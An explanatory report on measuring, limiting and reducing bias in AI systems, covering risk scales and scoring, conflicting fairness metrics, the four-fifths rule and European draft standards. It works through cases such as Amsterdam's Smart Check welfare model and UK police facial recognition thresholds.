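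One of Mantelero's examples is personalised medicine, where a biased system may affect both the right to health and the right not to suffer discrimination. An assessor should rate the risk to each right separately, because a single rating for "bias" could hide the fact that even a modest difference between groups can endanger some patients' lives.

Any scale also needs a description of each level. Saeri, Graham and colleagues adapted the scale below from earlier scales of AI harm and used it in a large survey of AI experts. The full version covers ten areas of harm.

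| Level | Differential treatment | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or noticeable bias | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Clear to systemic discrimination | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
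| Catastrophic | Systemic oppression at global scale | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

This scale suits comparisons between worldwide risks, but it would not help a single employer much. Even clear discrimination by the screening tool would be "minor", so nearly every bias the employer found would fall into the bottom two levels. An employer needs finer steps at the lower end, for example to distinguish between losing an interview, losing a job and spending a year out of work.

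### Combining probability and severity

The usual way to combine the probability and severity of harms is to multiply them for each harm and add up the results, which gives the expected risk. Lai and colleagues applied this to face recognition at a security checkpoint. They multiplied the rate of each of the two types of error by a weight for its impact, then added the results. With equal weights, the risk was 0.1236 for women and 0.0750 for men, mainly because the system more often failed to recognise women.

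The choice of weights can affect the result more than the measured error rates do. With equal weights, the formula gives the screening tool a score of 0.30 for group A (a 20% miss rate plus a 10% false positive rate) and 0.45 for group B. But an employer might consider interviewing an unqualified person ten times as bad as missing a good one. The scores then become 1.20 and 1.35, which makes the groups look almost equal. The tool is as biased as before, but most of each score now reflects the time the employer wastes on interviews with unqualified people.

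A single score also makes mistakes hard to notice. Lai and colleagues suggest giving a false match ten times the weight of a failure to recognise someone, because a false match could let an impostor through. In their example for people born in the 1930s, they apply the weight to the wrong error and get a score of 0.2092, when their formula and error rates give 0.0328.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is especially doubtful when severity is a level on a scale, because the levels show which harm is worse but not by how much. Suppose a voice assistant often misunderstands a regional accent, and an assessor scores this risk 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity. A triage tool sometimes sends seriously ill patients home, and the assessor scores that risk 3 for both. The voice assistant ranks first, by 10 to 9. Yet in the financial column of the table above, the upper limit rises a hundredfold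 with each of the first four levels. If severity rose like that, the triage tool's risk would be 60 times the voice assistant's.

Averages also hide who bears the harm. The screening tool misses 22.5% of all qualified applicants, which is close to the 20% for group A because group A is much larger. Separate figures for group B help, but they are averages too. Suppose 20 of group B's 60 qualified applicants had taken time out to care for someone, and the tool missed 15 of them. It would have missed only six of the other 40, or 15%, which is better than in group A. Most of the harm in group B would fall on carers, and a remedy aimed at the group as a whole might not reach them.

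Risk scoring has a good defence against the general complaint that rights cannot be measured. Gasiola and colleagues argue that unless regulators treat every AI system the same, someone has to compare risks to decide which systems need more attention. Courts already compare interferences with rights when they decide which right prevails in a case. Without numbers, people would still make these judgements, but they would be harder to check. The error in the face recognition example is visible only because the paper includes its numbers.

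This reply justifies ranking harms but not multiplying the ranks. A grid like the one the EDPS reproduces avoids multiplication, although someone still has to choose the ratings. Gasiola and colleagues also describe a "severity-first" approach, in which an assessor rates severity and estimates probability only for harms above some threshold. They argue that the AI Act implicitly works this way, since it bans some uses of AI however rarely they would cause harm. A severity-first approach is less likely to overlook a grave but unlikely harm, which can have a low expected risk.

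Under the severity-first approach, a bias that does a small harm to each of many people may fall below the threshold before anyone counts how many it affects. The assessor can prevent this by including the number of people affected, and how often the same people are affected, in the severity rating.

### How experts rated discrimination

When data are missing, an organisation can ask experts. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The study involved 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The experts considered 24 risks, looking five years ahead.

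Two of the risks concern bias: unfair discrimination and misrepresentation, in which 100 participants said they had expertise, and unequal performance across groups, in which 89 did. For each risk in their field, experts distributed 100 points across five severity levels, once assuming that organisations and governments took no new measures and once assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

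Neither bias risk was among the five with the highest average severity, which scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5 if no new measures were taken. Those five were dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Bias was also not among the five risks participants most often chose when asked what concerned them most.

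However, the experts on average gave every one of the 24 risks, including bias, at least a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, even with practical measures in place. For differential treatment, the scale describes catastrophic harm as systemic oppression across the world. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have been thinking of financial losses instead. The averages also have a weakness, since an even split between "negligible" and "catastrophic" harm gives the same score as certainty of "substantial" harm.

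The experts approached the question differently in their comments. One gave a 70% probability to substantial harm from discrimination and 30% to severe harm, because biased systems for hiring, credit and health care were spreading without adequate safeguards. Another was more worried about governments using AI to discriminate on purpose, and thought that unintended bias in hiring, insurance and lending would cost more than $2 billion a year. That loss counts as "severe" in the financial column, but the discrimination causing it could count as only "minor" in the differential treatment column.

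They also disagreed about who should deal with the problem. One expert thought users were more responsible than the developers of general-purpose AI, comparing the developers to people who make knives. Another blamed cloud providers, because they decide which bias checks their customers can buy and at what price.

These ratings summarise experts' beliefs rather than measured frequencies. Some participants had volunteered, 79% came from Europe or North America, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The results are more useful to someone dividing a budget between kinds of AI risk than to an employer assessing one tool. The findings for particular industries are a little closer to that employer's needs. For example, experts rated health care's vulnerability to discrimination at a median of 4 out of 5.

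One participant asked whether the survey meant the total harm from a biased system or the difference from what would happen without it. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function. Some versions overestimate it in certain groups, whose members are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance would not cover.

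The employer also has to choose what to compare the tool with. If its recruiters, working without the tool, would miss 40% of group B's qualified applicants, they would reject 24 of them per round, three more than the tool's 21. But the tool still rejects nine more than it would if it missed qualified applicants in group B at the same rate as in group A. If the register records both figures, whoever decides on the risk can see that the tool is an improvement on the recruiters and that it could be better.

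## How much bias is acceptable, and who decides?

After estimating a bias risk, an employer still has to decide whether it is acceptable. With the screening tool in the previous section, about nine qualified people from group B lose their chance in each hiring round. Someone has to choose the acceptance criterion that determines whether this figure passes, and that choice is partly moral.

### Why limits come before tests

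Suppose the employer tests the tool first and chooses a limit afterwards. It could compare precision and report a gap of less than four points, or compare selection rates and report a ratio of 0.855. If someone insisted on true positive rates, it could set the limit at 20 points, and the tool's 15-point gap would pass. Each report would be accurate, so an inspector would find it hard to object. If the employer had written down a 10-point limit for true positive rates before the test, the tool would have failed.

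The final draft of ISO/IEC's specification on unwanted bias, TS 12791, requires organisations to set tolerances for "functional correctness", or how reliably a system gives correct results, before they evaluate it. They must document why they chose those tolerances and how they relate to the system's intended use and operating conditions. Every criterion must be testable, and any criterion about outputs must be quantitative. For example, an organisation would have to replace "the tool should be fair to women" with a criterion such as "the tool may miss at most 20% of qualified women".

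If correctness differs between groups, the organisation must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain why. It must also declare who took part in the decision, and those people must say whether they are satisfied with how the system works. The clause doesn't specify what happens if they aren't satisfied.

Article 9 of the AI Act similarly requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance. Neither text gives any numbers. Davis and Schmidt point out that the ISO/IEC specification does not address the disputed questions of what bias is and how far organisations should reduce it.

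A limit also needs a rule for uncertain results. The 95% interval for the screening tool's gap runs from about 2 to 28 points. With a limit of 10 points, the tool passes if an inspector has to prove a breach, because the true gap could be below 10, but fails if the provider has to prove compliance, because the gap could also be above 10. According to Napolitano, a draft European standard on bias puts the burden of proof on the provider.

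Under this rule, a tool that found exactly 80% of the qualified applicants in both groups would still fail if the test included only 60 qualified people from group B, because the interval would extend 11 points either side of zero. The provider would need about 80 to pass. This gives it a reason to test more people from small groups, whereas a rule that requires proof of a breach gives companies a reason to test few. For very small groups, the provider may never find enough people and would have to justify a wider tolerance.

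### When fairness metrics conflict

A provider usually cannot meet a tolerance of zero for every fairness metric when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group is qualified.

Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, TPR and FPR the true and false positive rates, and PPV the precision. Qualified people whom the tool advances make up p × TPR of the group, and unqualified people whom it advances make up (1 − p) × FPR. Precision is the first figure divided by the sum of both:

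PPV = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Solving this for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate, everything on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p), so their false positive rates must differ whenever their base rates do. The only exceptions are tools that advance no unqualified people or no qualified people.

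Napolitano imagines 100 applicants with blue shoes, of whom 50 are qualified, and 100 with red shoes, of whom 20 are qualified. The table shows what happens if precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each group.

| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and advanced | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified and advanced | 10 | 4 |
| False positive rate | 10 ÷ 50 = 20% | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |

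The provider could make the false positive rates equal, at 10% for example, while still finding 80% of the qualified people in each group. The tool would then advance five unqualified applicants with blue shoes and eight with red shoes. One in nine recommended blue-shoe applicants would be unqualified (89% precision), compared with one in three red-shoe applicants (67% precision). Recruiters who noticed the difference might start to discount red-shoe recommendations.

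Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a similar result for numerical scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Scores are calibrated if, in every group, 70% of the people given a 70% score turn out to be positive cases, and likewise for other scores. Calibrated scores cannot also give both groups the same average score among positive cases and the same average among negative cases, unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

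Both papers addressed a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS had labelled 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, compared with 23% of white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending equally accurately for both groups. Each side was roughly right about its own metric. Because the two groups had different reoffending rates in the data, no adjustment to the scores could have satisfied both sides.

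People sometimes use the result to excuse gaps it does not explain. In the screening example, 30% of each group is qualified, so the employer's 15-point gap is not mathematically necessary. When base rates differ only slightly, the conflict is also small. With base rates of 30% and 25%, and precision and true positive rates of 80% as before, the false positive rates are 8.6% and 6.7%, a difference within a two-point tolerance.

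Measured base rates can be wrong, too. If the label "qualified" comes from recruiters who underrated people with red shoes, more than 20 of the red-shoe applicants may actually be qualified. A provider that accepts the measured rate could build the recruiters' prejudice into its limits.

When fairness metrics really do conflict, the choice of metric determines which applicants lose out. One of Napolitano's options is to recommend 30 people from each group, which leaves out at least 20 qualified applicants with blue shoes and includes at least ten unqualified ones with red shoes. Recommending 80% of the qualified people in each group leaves out ten with blue shoes and four with red. A formula can't settle which option is better. Someone who thinks the base rates themselves result from past exclusion may prefer the first, because the second carries the effects of that exclusion into the next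 round of hiring.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical limit is the American four-fifths rule. If an employer selects one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate, federal agencies generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disproportionately excludes the first group. California's fair employment agency published the rule in 1972, reportedly as a compromise between advisers who wanted 70% and others who wanted 90%. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978 in their *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*.

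US agencies described the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference in selection rates can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people. A selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate isn't automatically unlawful, since the employer can try to show that the procedure is related to the job. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four justices of the US Supreme Court observed that the rule had provided no more than a rule of thumb for the courts.

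Its great advantage is that it needs only a count of who applied and who got through, so nobody has to decide who was qualified. For the same reason, a tool can pass while missing many qualified people, as the screening tool does.

A worse tool could score even better on the ratio of selection rates. Suppose it advanced exactly the 300 qualified applicants among group A's 1,000, but picked 60 of group B's 200 applicants at random. It would select 30% of each group, a perfect ratio of 1, while rejecting about 42 of group B's 60 qualified applicants.

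A tool can also fail the selection ratio test even though its precision and true positive rates are equal across groups. The shoe tool in the table selects 50% of one group and 20% of the other, a ratio of 0.4, which is well below the 0.8 threshold. The provider could reach 0.8 by advancing 20 more unqualified applicants with red shoes, but the employer would reject them at interview.

The result also depends on which outcome the assessor counts. If a bank approves 98% of one group's loan applications and 92% of another's, the ratio of approval rates is 0.94, which is close to parity, but the bank refuses the second group four times as often as the first.

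The Supreme Court ruled in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that an employer cannot excuse a test's unequal pass rates by pointing to its final promotion numbers. Black state employees had passed a written promotion test at 68% of the white rate, but Connecticut then promoted a larger share of the black candidates than of the white ones. The Court held by five votes to four that the law protects individual employees, including those the test had eliminated. An employer that uses a screening tool should therefore check the tool's results as well as its final hires.

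The rule is useful as an easy check for possible bias, as long as nobody treats a pass as showing that there is none. It does not define what level of bias is acceptable for an employer.

### Two European drafts

Two European standards, still in draft in late 2026, let providers choose their own numerical limits but regulate how they choose them. The first, CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228, covers risk management in general. It requires providers to establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but sets no acceptable levels. Managers must adopt a policy for setting the criteria, and the draft distinguishes criteria for each remaining risk from criteria for all remaining risks combined. The overall criteria matter for bias because a hiring tool could stay just inside its limits for women, for older people and for migrants, and still treat older migrant women very badly.

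Providers must also consider the "state of the art" when judging whether a system is suitable for sale. CEN-CENELEC defines this as generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. This is risky because a whole industry can adopt the same bad practice, as with the hospital algorithms that predicted costs instead of illness.

An annex on fundamental rights covers how protection varies between rights and how to set criteria for interfering with them. The annex is "informative", which in standards means it offers guidance without adding requirements.

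The second draft, prEN 18283, deals specifically with bias. Napolitano explains that it would require each provider to write a "bias profile" and include it in the system's technical documentation. The provider would start with the characteristics in Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and identify the groups at risk. It would then choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set its error tolerances before testing. According to the draft, a provider cannot optimise all the metrics at once.

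An invented profile for a screening tool might include these entries:

| At-risk group | Risk | Metric and reason | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | The tool ranks qualified women too low for anyone to read their CVs | True positive rate, because the harm falls on qualified applicants | 5 points |
| Applicants over 50 | Recruiters stop trusting the tool's recommendations of older people | Precision, because unreliable recommendations cause the distrust | 5 points |
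| Blind applicants | The tool cannot read CVs made with certain software | Share of CVs it fails to process, because these people get no ranking | 1 point |

Article 21 is a good starting point because its list is long and open-ended. It includes social origin and birth, which probably cover caste, as well as disability, language and property. But it does not mention carers, so a provider that checked only the listed grounds could overlook applicants who took time out to look after someone.

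The draft's published scope has a related weakness. StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* describes the standard as covering bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", which leaves out the people affected by the system. A provider that failed to specify something could argue that the resulting bias is outside the standard, although the duty to start from Article 21 makes that argument harder.

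Providers must test the data and the system's outputs, but testing the system's real-world effects is only recommended. A provider could comply and still miss a serious bias, especially if it compares the outputs with a bad label, such as the costs used in the hospital algorithm.

The drafters may have limited room to go further. *It's complicated* (2025) points out that if the AI Act requires discrimination tests only for input data, a standard may not be able to require them for outputs.

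### Can a right have a tolerance?

Some critics object to the idea of an acceptable level of discrimination. Gornet and Maxwell consider such a level legally unacceptable. In *Managing the safety, health and fundamental right risks of AI systems*, a post on a European standards forum, Prinzie writes that methods exist for setting acceptable risks to health and safety but are lacking for rights, and that a system's benefits typically cannot compensate for infringing a right. Prinzie gives the example of a system that wrongly rejects a student from an education programme.

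Because of similar doubts, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) recommends that standards for assessing conformity leave out effects on rights. Providers and deployers would assess those effects themselves, following guidance from public authorities rather than a formal standard. Performance metrics could still help them understand how a system might affect people's rights.

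One reply is that the law already limits most rights. Article 52 of the Charter permits a limit that is provided for by law, respects the essence of the right, and is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. A few rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no limits. Gasiola and colleagues find the same kind of balancing in the AI Act, which bans systems that infer workers' emotions but allows them for medical or safety reasons. They also hold that harm to the core of a right always outweighs a system's purpose.

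With narrow exceptions, EU discrimination law does not allow an employer to reject women because they are women, so it makes no sense to set a tolerance for a tool that does this. But a neutral criterion that disadvantages women, such as continuous service, can be lawful if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A tolerance can help decide when a disparity caused by such a criterion needs investigation and justification.

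A policy of zero tolerance for bias is also impossible to verify, because no test on a limited number of people can show that a disparity is exactly zero. An organisation that claims zero tolerance will therefore apply some other limit in practice, probably without writing it down.

These replies show that tolerances can be compatible with rights, but not that meeting a tolerance makes a system lawful. Courts judge proportionality after hearing both sides, while a provider setting a limit weighs other people's rights against its own costs. Prinzie's student should be able to complain even if the tool met every limit and admitted other students correctly.

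Assessors can also keep a benefit to one right from hiding damage to another. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the rights assessment method published by the European Commission uses four levels of likelihood and severity for each right. It does not use numerical scores or average across rights, so strong privacy protection cannot cancel out discrimination.

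British safety law partly addresses Gornet and Maxwell's worry that companies will stop improving once they meet a threshold. It requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means continuing until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The AI Act similarly requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible. Under this approach, a provider must keep reducing bias even after meeting its limit. If its limit is five points and it could shrink a four-point gap to one with an afternoon's work, it should do so.

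### Who should set the limits?

Napolitano's main objection to the European approach is that companies decide what is fair and the people affected cannot see what the companies chose. Individuals have some rights to an explanation of an automated decision, but no right to know in advance which metric the provider chose, what bias it found or how much it considers acceptable. Only the provider and the authorities see the bias profile.

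Outsiders can sometimes uncover a problem. A person who had been refused credit challenged the decision, and the dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice in a case named after the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. But someone rejected because of a badly chosen limit in a screening tool may never learn that the limit exists.

Outside checks are rare as well. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act* notes that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance. Providers can also decide that a system on the Act's high-risk list poses no significant risk, which exempts it from most of the requirements. Gasiola and colleagues warn that if providers can choose how they calculate risk, they could pick a method that puts a system in a lower risk category.

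Standards bodies could take over more of these decisions from companies, but they have legitimacy problems of their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argues that the Act in effect delegates political decisions to them, although EU product law was supposed to leave them only technical ones. They also cannot find out from legislation how much bias is acceptable. Davis and Schwemer write in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Davis & Schwemer on Fairness in EU AI Law*, 2026) that the legal meaning of fairness is still unclear.

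Groups outside industry have some say in drafting the standards, but the Weizenbaum Institute notes that their input is not binding. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* records that the European Trade Union Confederation contributed to prEN 18228 and proposed more guidance on reducing bias for prEN 18283.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained in July 2025 about how the European Commission had handled the development of AI standards, according to a file from the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The case record, published with a reply from the European Commission (2026), lists no finding of maladministration. But the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

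Parliaments or regulators could instead set fixed national limits. They have a better democratic claim than companies to decide how much inequality is tolerable, and a fixed limit would stop companies from choosing whatever limit their products can meet. But one limit would not suit every use, because a gap that hardly matters elsewhere could lead to deaths in cancer screening. A single compulsory metric would also be wrong for some uses, since false positives hurt innocent people in fraud detection but mostly waste recruiters' time in hiring. And a tool could meet a limit on selection rates by picking group B's applicants at random.

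Fixed limits work better when they cover a narrow use. The FDA's draft guidance on pulse oximeters limits how much readings may differ between skin tones, which is practical because a blood test gives the correct value and nobody benefits from an overestimate. Regulators could set similar limits for other well-understood uses. For the rest, they could require providers to propose and justify a metric and a tolerance, and reject inadequate justifications. The provider knows the system best, but it should not make the final decision about how many wrongly rejected people are acceptable.

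Publishing the tolerances would do the most to answer Napolitano's objection, and it should do providers little harm, since a provider can disclose that it accepts a five-point gap without revealing how its model works. Few job applicants would read the disclosure, but unions, equality bodies and journalists would. The researchers who tested cheap oximeters in intensive care units could argue that the FDA's proposed limit was too lenient because the FDA had published it. Only a company and its regulator can challenge a limit in an unpublished bias profile.

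## What can be done about a bias risk?

If a bias risk exceeds the organisation's limit, someone has to reduce it. Safety engineers prefer treatments that depend as little as possible on people behaving well. They would rather remove a dangerous blade than put a guard over it, and they rely on a warning label only when nothing better is practical. The AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to first reduce risks through design, then control the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and training.

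The table applies this ranking to bias, with the preferred treatments at the top.

| Treatment | What it can reach | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Not building or using the system | All the system's biases, including undiscovered ones | The system's benefits, and any bias in what replaces it |
| Changing the purpose or the target variable | Measurement bias from a poor proxy, and harm from a risky use | Finding a better label, or giving up the original use |
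| Changing the data or training | Representation, aggregation and learning bias, and some bias in labels | Collecting data, retraining and retesting |
| Changing decision thresholds | Unequal error rates, whatever their source | More errors of another kind |
| Adding human review | Mistakes that a reviewer can recognise | Staff time for every case |
| Warning users | Misuse and excessive trust | Little money, but users may ignore it |

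An organisation that buys a system may not have all these options. Bogdanov and colleagues distinguish "white box" systems, which the deployer can study or change, from "black box" systems, where the deployer has no access to the model or training data. The employer with the CV-screening tool could stop using it, move its cut-off or have recruiters check its results, but would need the provider to retrain the tool.

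### Stopping, or changing the purpose

Not using a system is the only treatment that works on biases nobody has found, and it can be temporary. Essex Police paused its use of live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), a statement from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator. A pause gives up less than abandoning a project, but people still have to do the work in the meantime, and they may be biased too.

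Changing an AI system's purpose can make the same mistakes less harmful. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, suggested that the city look for people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied, rather than fraud. A person flagged by mistake would then get an unnecessary letter instead of an investigation. Bias would still matter, because the people the system overlooked would miss out on money.

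Developers can also keep the system's purpose but change the target variable, which is what the model learns to predict. When the hospital algorithm's manufacturer tried a target other than cost alone, most of the measured bias disappeared. More data on costs could not have done this. But a better target may not exist, or its data may take years to collect.

### Changing the data or the training

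Developers can collect more examples of a poorly represented group, but this does not help when the labels are biased. Alternatively, they can reweight the existing records, which changes how much each one counts in training.

Suppose a city has records of 1,000 welfare investigations, 600 of people with Western nationalities and 400 of people with other nationalities. Investigators found problems in 50% of the Western cases and 70% of the others, or 58% overall. A model trained on these records will learn to associate anything more common among non-Western applicants with problems, even if its training data omits nationality.

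A common method of reweighting calculates how many records there would be with each combination of nationality and outcome if the two were unrelated. It then divides that number by the actual number to get the weight for those records.

| Kind of record | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 300 | 600 × 58% = 348 | 1.16 |
| Western, no problem | 300 | 600 × 42% = 252 | 0.84 |
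| Non-Western, problem found | 280 | 400 × 58% = 232 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 120 | 400 × 42% = 168 | 1.40 |

During training, a mistake on a record with a weight of 1.40 counts 1.4 times as much as a mistake on an unweighted one. The weighted share of problem cases is now 58% in both groups, so the model gains less from using signs of nationality to predict problem cases. The city needs people's nationality to calculate the weights, but not to score new applicants.

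Reweighting takes little work, and developers do not have to identify which labels are wrong. But it treats the whole gap between the groups as labelling error, which might be about right if investigators had been prejudiced. If part of the gap is real, for example because some applicants find the forms harder to understand, the model will get worse at predicting errors in applications.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

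Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project, and Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city developed the model.

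The city began designing Smart Check in 2019 because it wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, so a mistaken flag can be very unpleasant even if the person eventually gets the benefit.

The city took many precautions. It chose a type of model whose predictions are fairly easy to understand, and limited it to 15 features, leaving out gender, nationality, age and postcode. It consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte. The *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check in the national Algorithm Register lists assessments of the system's effects on privacy and human rights.

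The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 that included benefit recipients. It dropped several features, including age, in response to the council's comments. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop altogether, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city continued.

Smart Check learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half the cases in the training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the label was partly subjective.

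To measure bias, the city compared the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Other fairness metrics gave different results. In one comparison by Lighthouse Reports, the original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, so the non-Dutch rate was 29% higher. Among applicants with nothing to investigate, it flagged 43.9% of the non-Dutch and 25.9% of the Dutch, which made the non-Dutch rate 70% higher. However, the model's flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants.

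The city first tested the model on about 11 months of recent applications. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, without consequences for the applicants. The model was biased against migrants and men, so the city reweighted the training data by nationality, in the same direction as in the example above. The nationality gap almost disappeared in testing, and the model appeared to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city then piloted it on nearly 1,600 real applications, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports.

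| | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged, by nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, in testing | Non-Dutch, by 30%; non-Western, almost twice as likely | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Almost no gap | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The bias had reversed. The model also flagged more people than the city had hoped, and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

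Lighthouse Reports thinks the excess of flags came from a threshold that was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data with so many problem cases. The reversal is harder to explain. Smart Check did not use nationality, so the reweighting could only work through features associated with it, and those associations may have differed among the new applicants. Chance may also have contributed. If the model had wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the rate for women would be about 22% higher, but the 95% interval for the difference between the rates would run from roughly −1 to 5 percentage points.

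Lighthouse Reports found that reweighting also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, to the parents' disadvantage. The city had not checked for this. De Zwart had warned the city that correcting for nationality would not guarantee fairness to combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

Members of the team wanted about one more year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

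Stopping was sensible because the pilot had found no benefit to weigh against the bias. However, it returned the work to caseworkers who were biased against women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's analysis. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by 2025.

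The pilot exposed real applicants to investigations based on an unproven model. It would have been safer to repeat the earlier test with the reweighted model and new applications, without consequences for applicants. This would have taken more staff time, but it might have revealed the reversal before the model affected anyone.

### Changing the threshold

Many systems give each person a score, and the organisation chooses the threshold at which it acts. Smart Check flagged applicants who scored above 0.56. With a higher threshold, such a system flags fewer people by mistake but misses more genuine cases. Raising the threshold is quick and does not require retraining, but it leaves the cause of the bias in place.

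An organisation can also set a different threshold for each group. The screening tool in the earlier example advances 80% of qualified applicants in group A but only 65% (39 of 60) in group B. Suppose the threshold is 60 points for everyone, and lowering it to 52 for group B would advance nine more qualified applicants and ten more unqualified ones. The tool would then advance 48 of the 60 qualified applicants in group B, matching group A's 80%, but the unqualified share of everyone it advances from group B would rise from about a quarter to a third.

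The employer could also close the gap by raising the threshold for group A until the tool missed 35% of qualified people there as well. This would satisfy the same fairness metric, but the tool would miss an additional 45 qualified people in group A and identify no more in group B. Organisations should therefore look at each group's results as well as the gap between them.

Group-specific thresholds are often illegal. The US Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from using different cut-off scores on job-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. EU law would probably treat a lower threshold for one sex or ethnic group as direct discrimination, unless it fell within the limited exceptions for positive action. Reweighting is easier to defend because the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. However, the training process still uses group membership,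 which courts may not always accept.

British police tried raising the threshold for a possible facial recognition match for everyone, then reversed the change. They use Cognitec software to compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey reported on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025). Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software produced more false matches for women, black people and people aged 40 and under. The council ordered a higher threshold, but withdrew the order the following month after forces complained of too few leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

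The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports an official test that makes the choice clearer. Researchers searched for 401 volunteers in a database of about 180,000 photographs. The false-match columns below cover searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was wrong.

| Threshold | Right person found, when in the database | False match, white women | False match, black women | False match, black men |
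|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 3.2% | 38.5% | 6.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false matches but created a new disparity. The software now found 98% of Asian people who were in the database, 91% of white people and 87% of black people. The two types of error harm different people, because a false match can make an innocent person a suspect, while a missed match may leave a crime unsolved.

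The police lost far more leads than expected from the test. One likely reason is that the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear, whereas police often use poor images from security cameras. Another is that some of the lost leads were false matches, which the higher threshold was meant to remove. The count of possible matches includes these, so it overstates how many useful leads the police lost.

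The Home Office (the ministry responsible for policing) and the police council refused to tell reporters which threshold the police now use. But the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports a success rate of over 99% at the operational setting when the right person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the racial gaps in false matches were large. A threshold of 0.85 might have been a reasonable compromise, although it would need testing on real police images.

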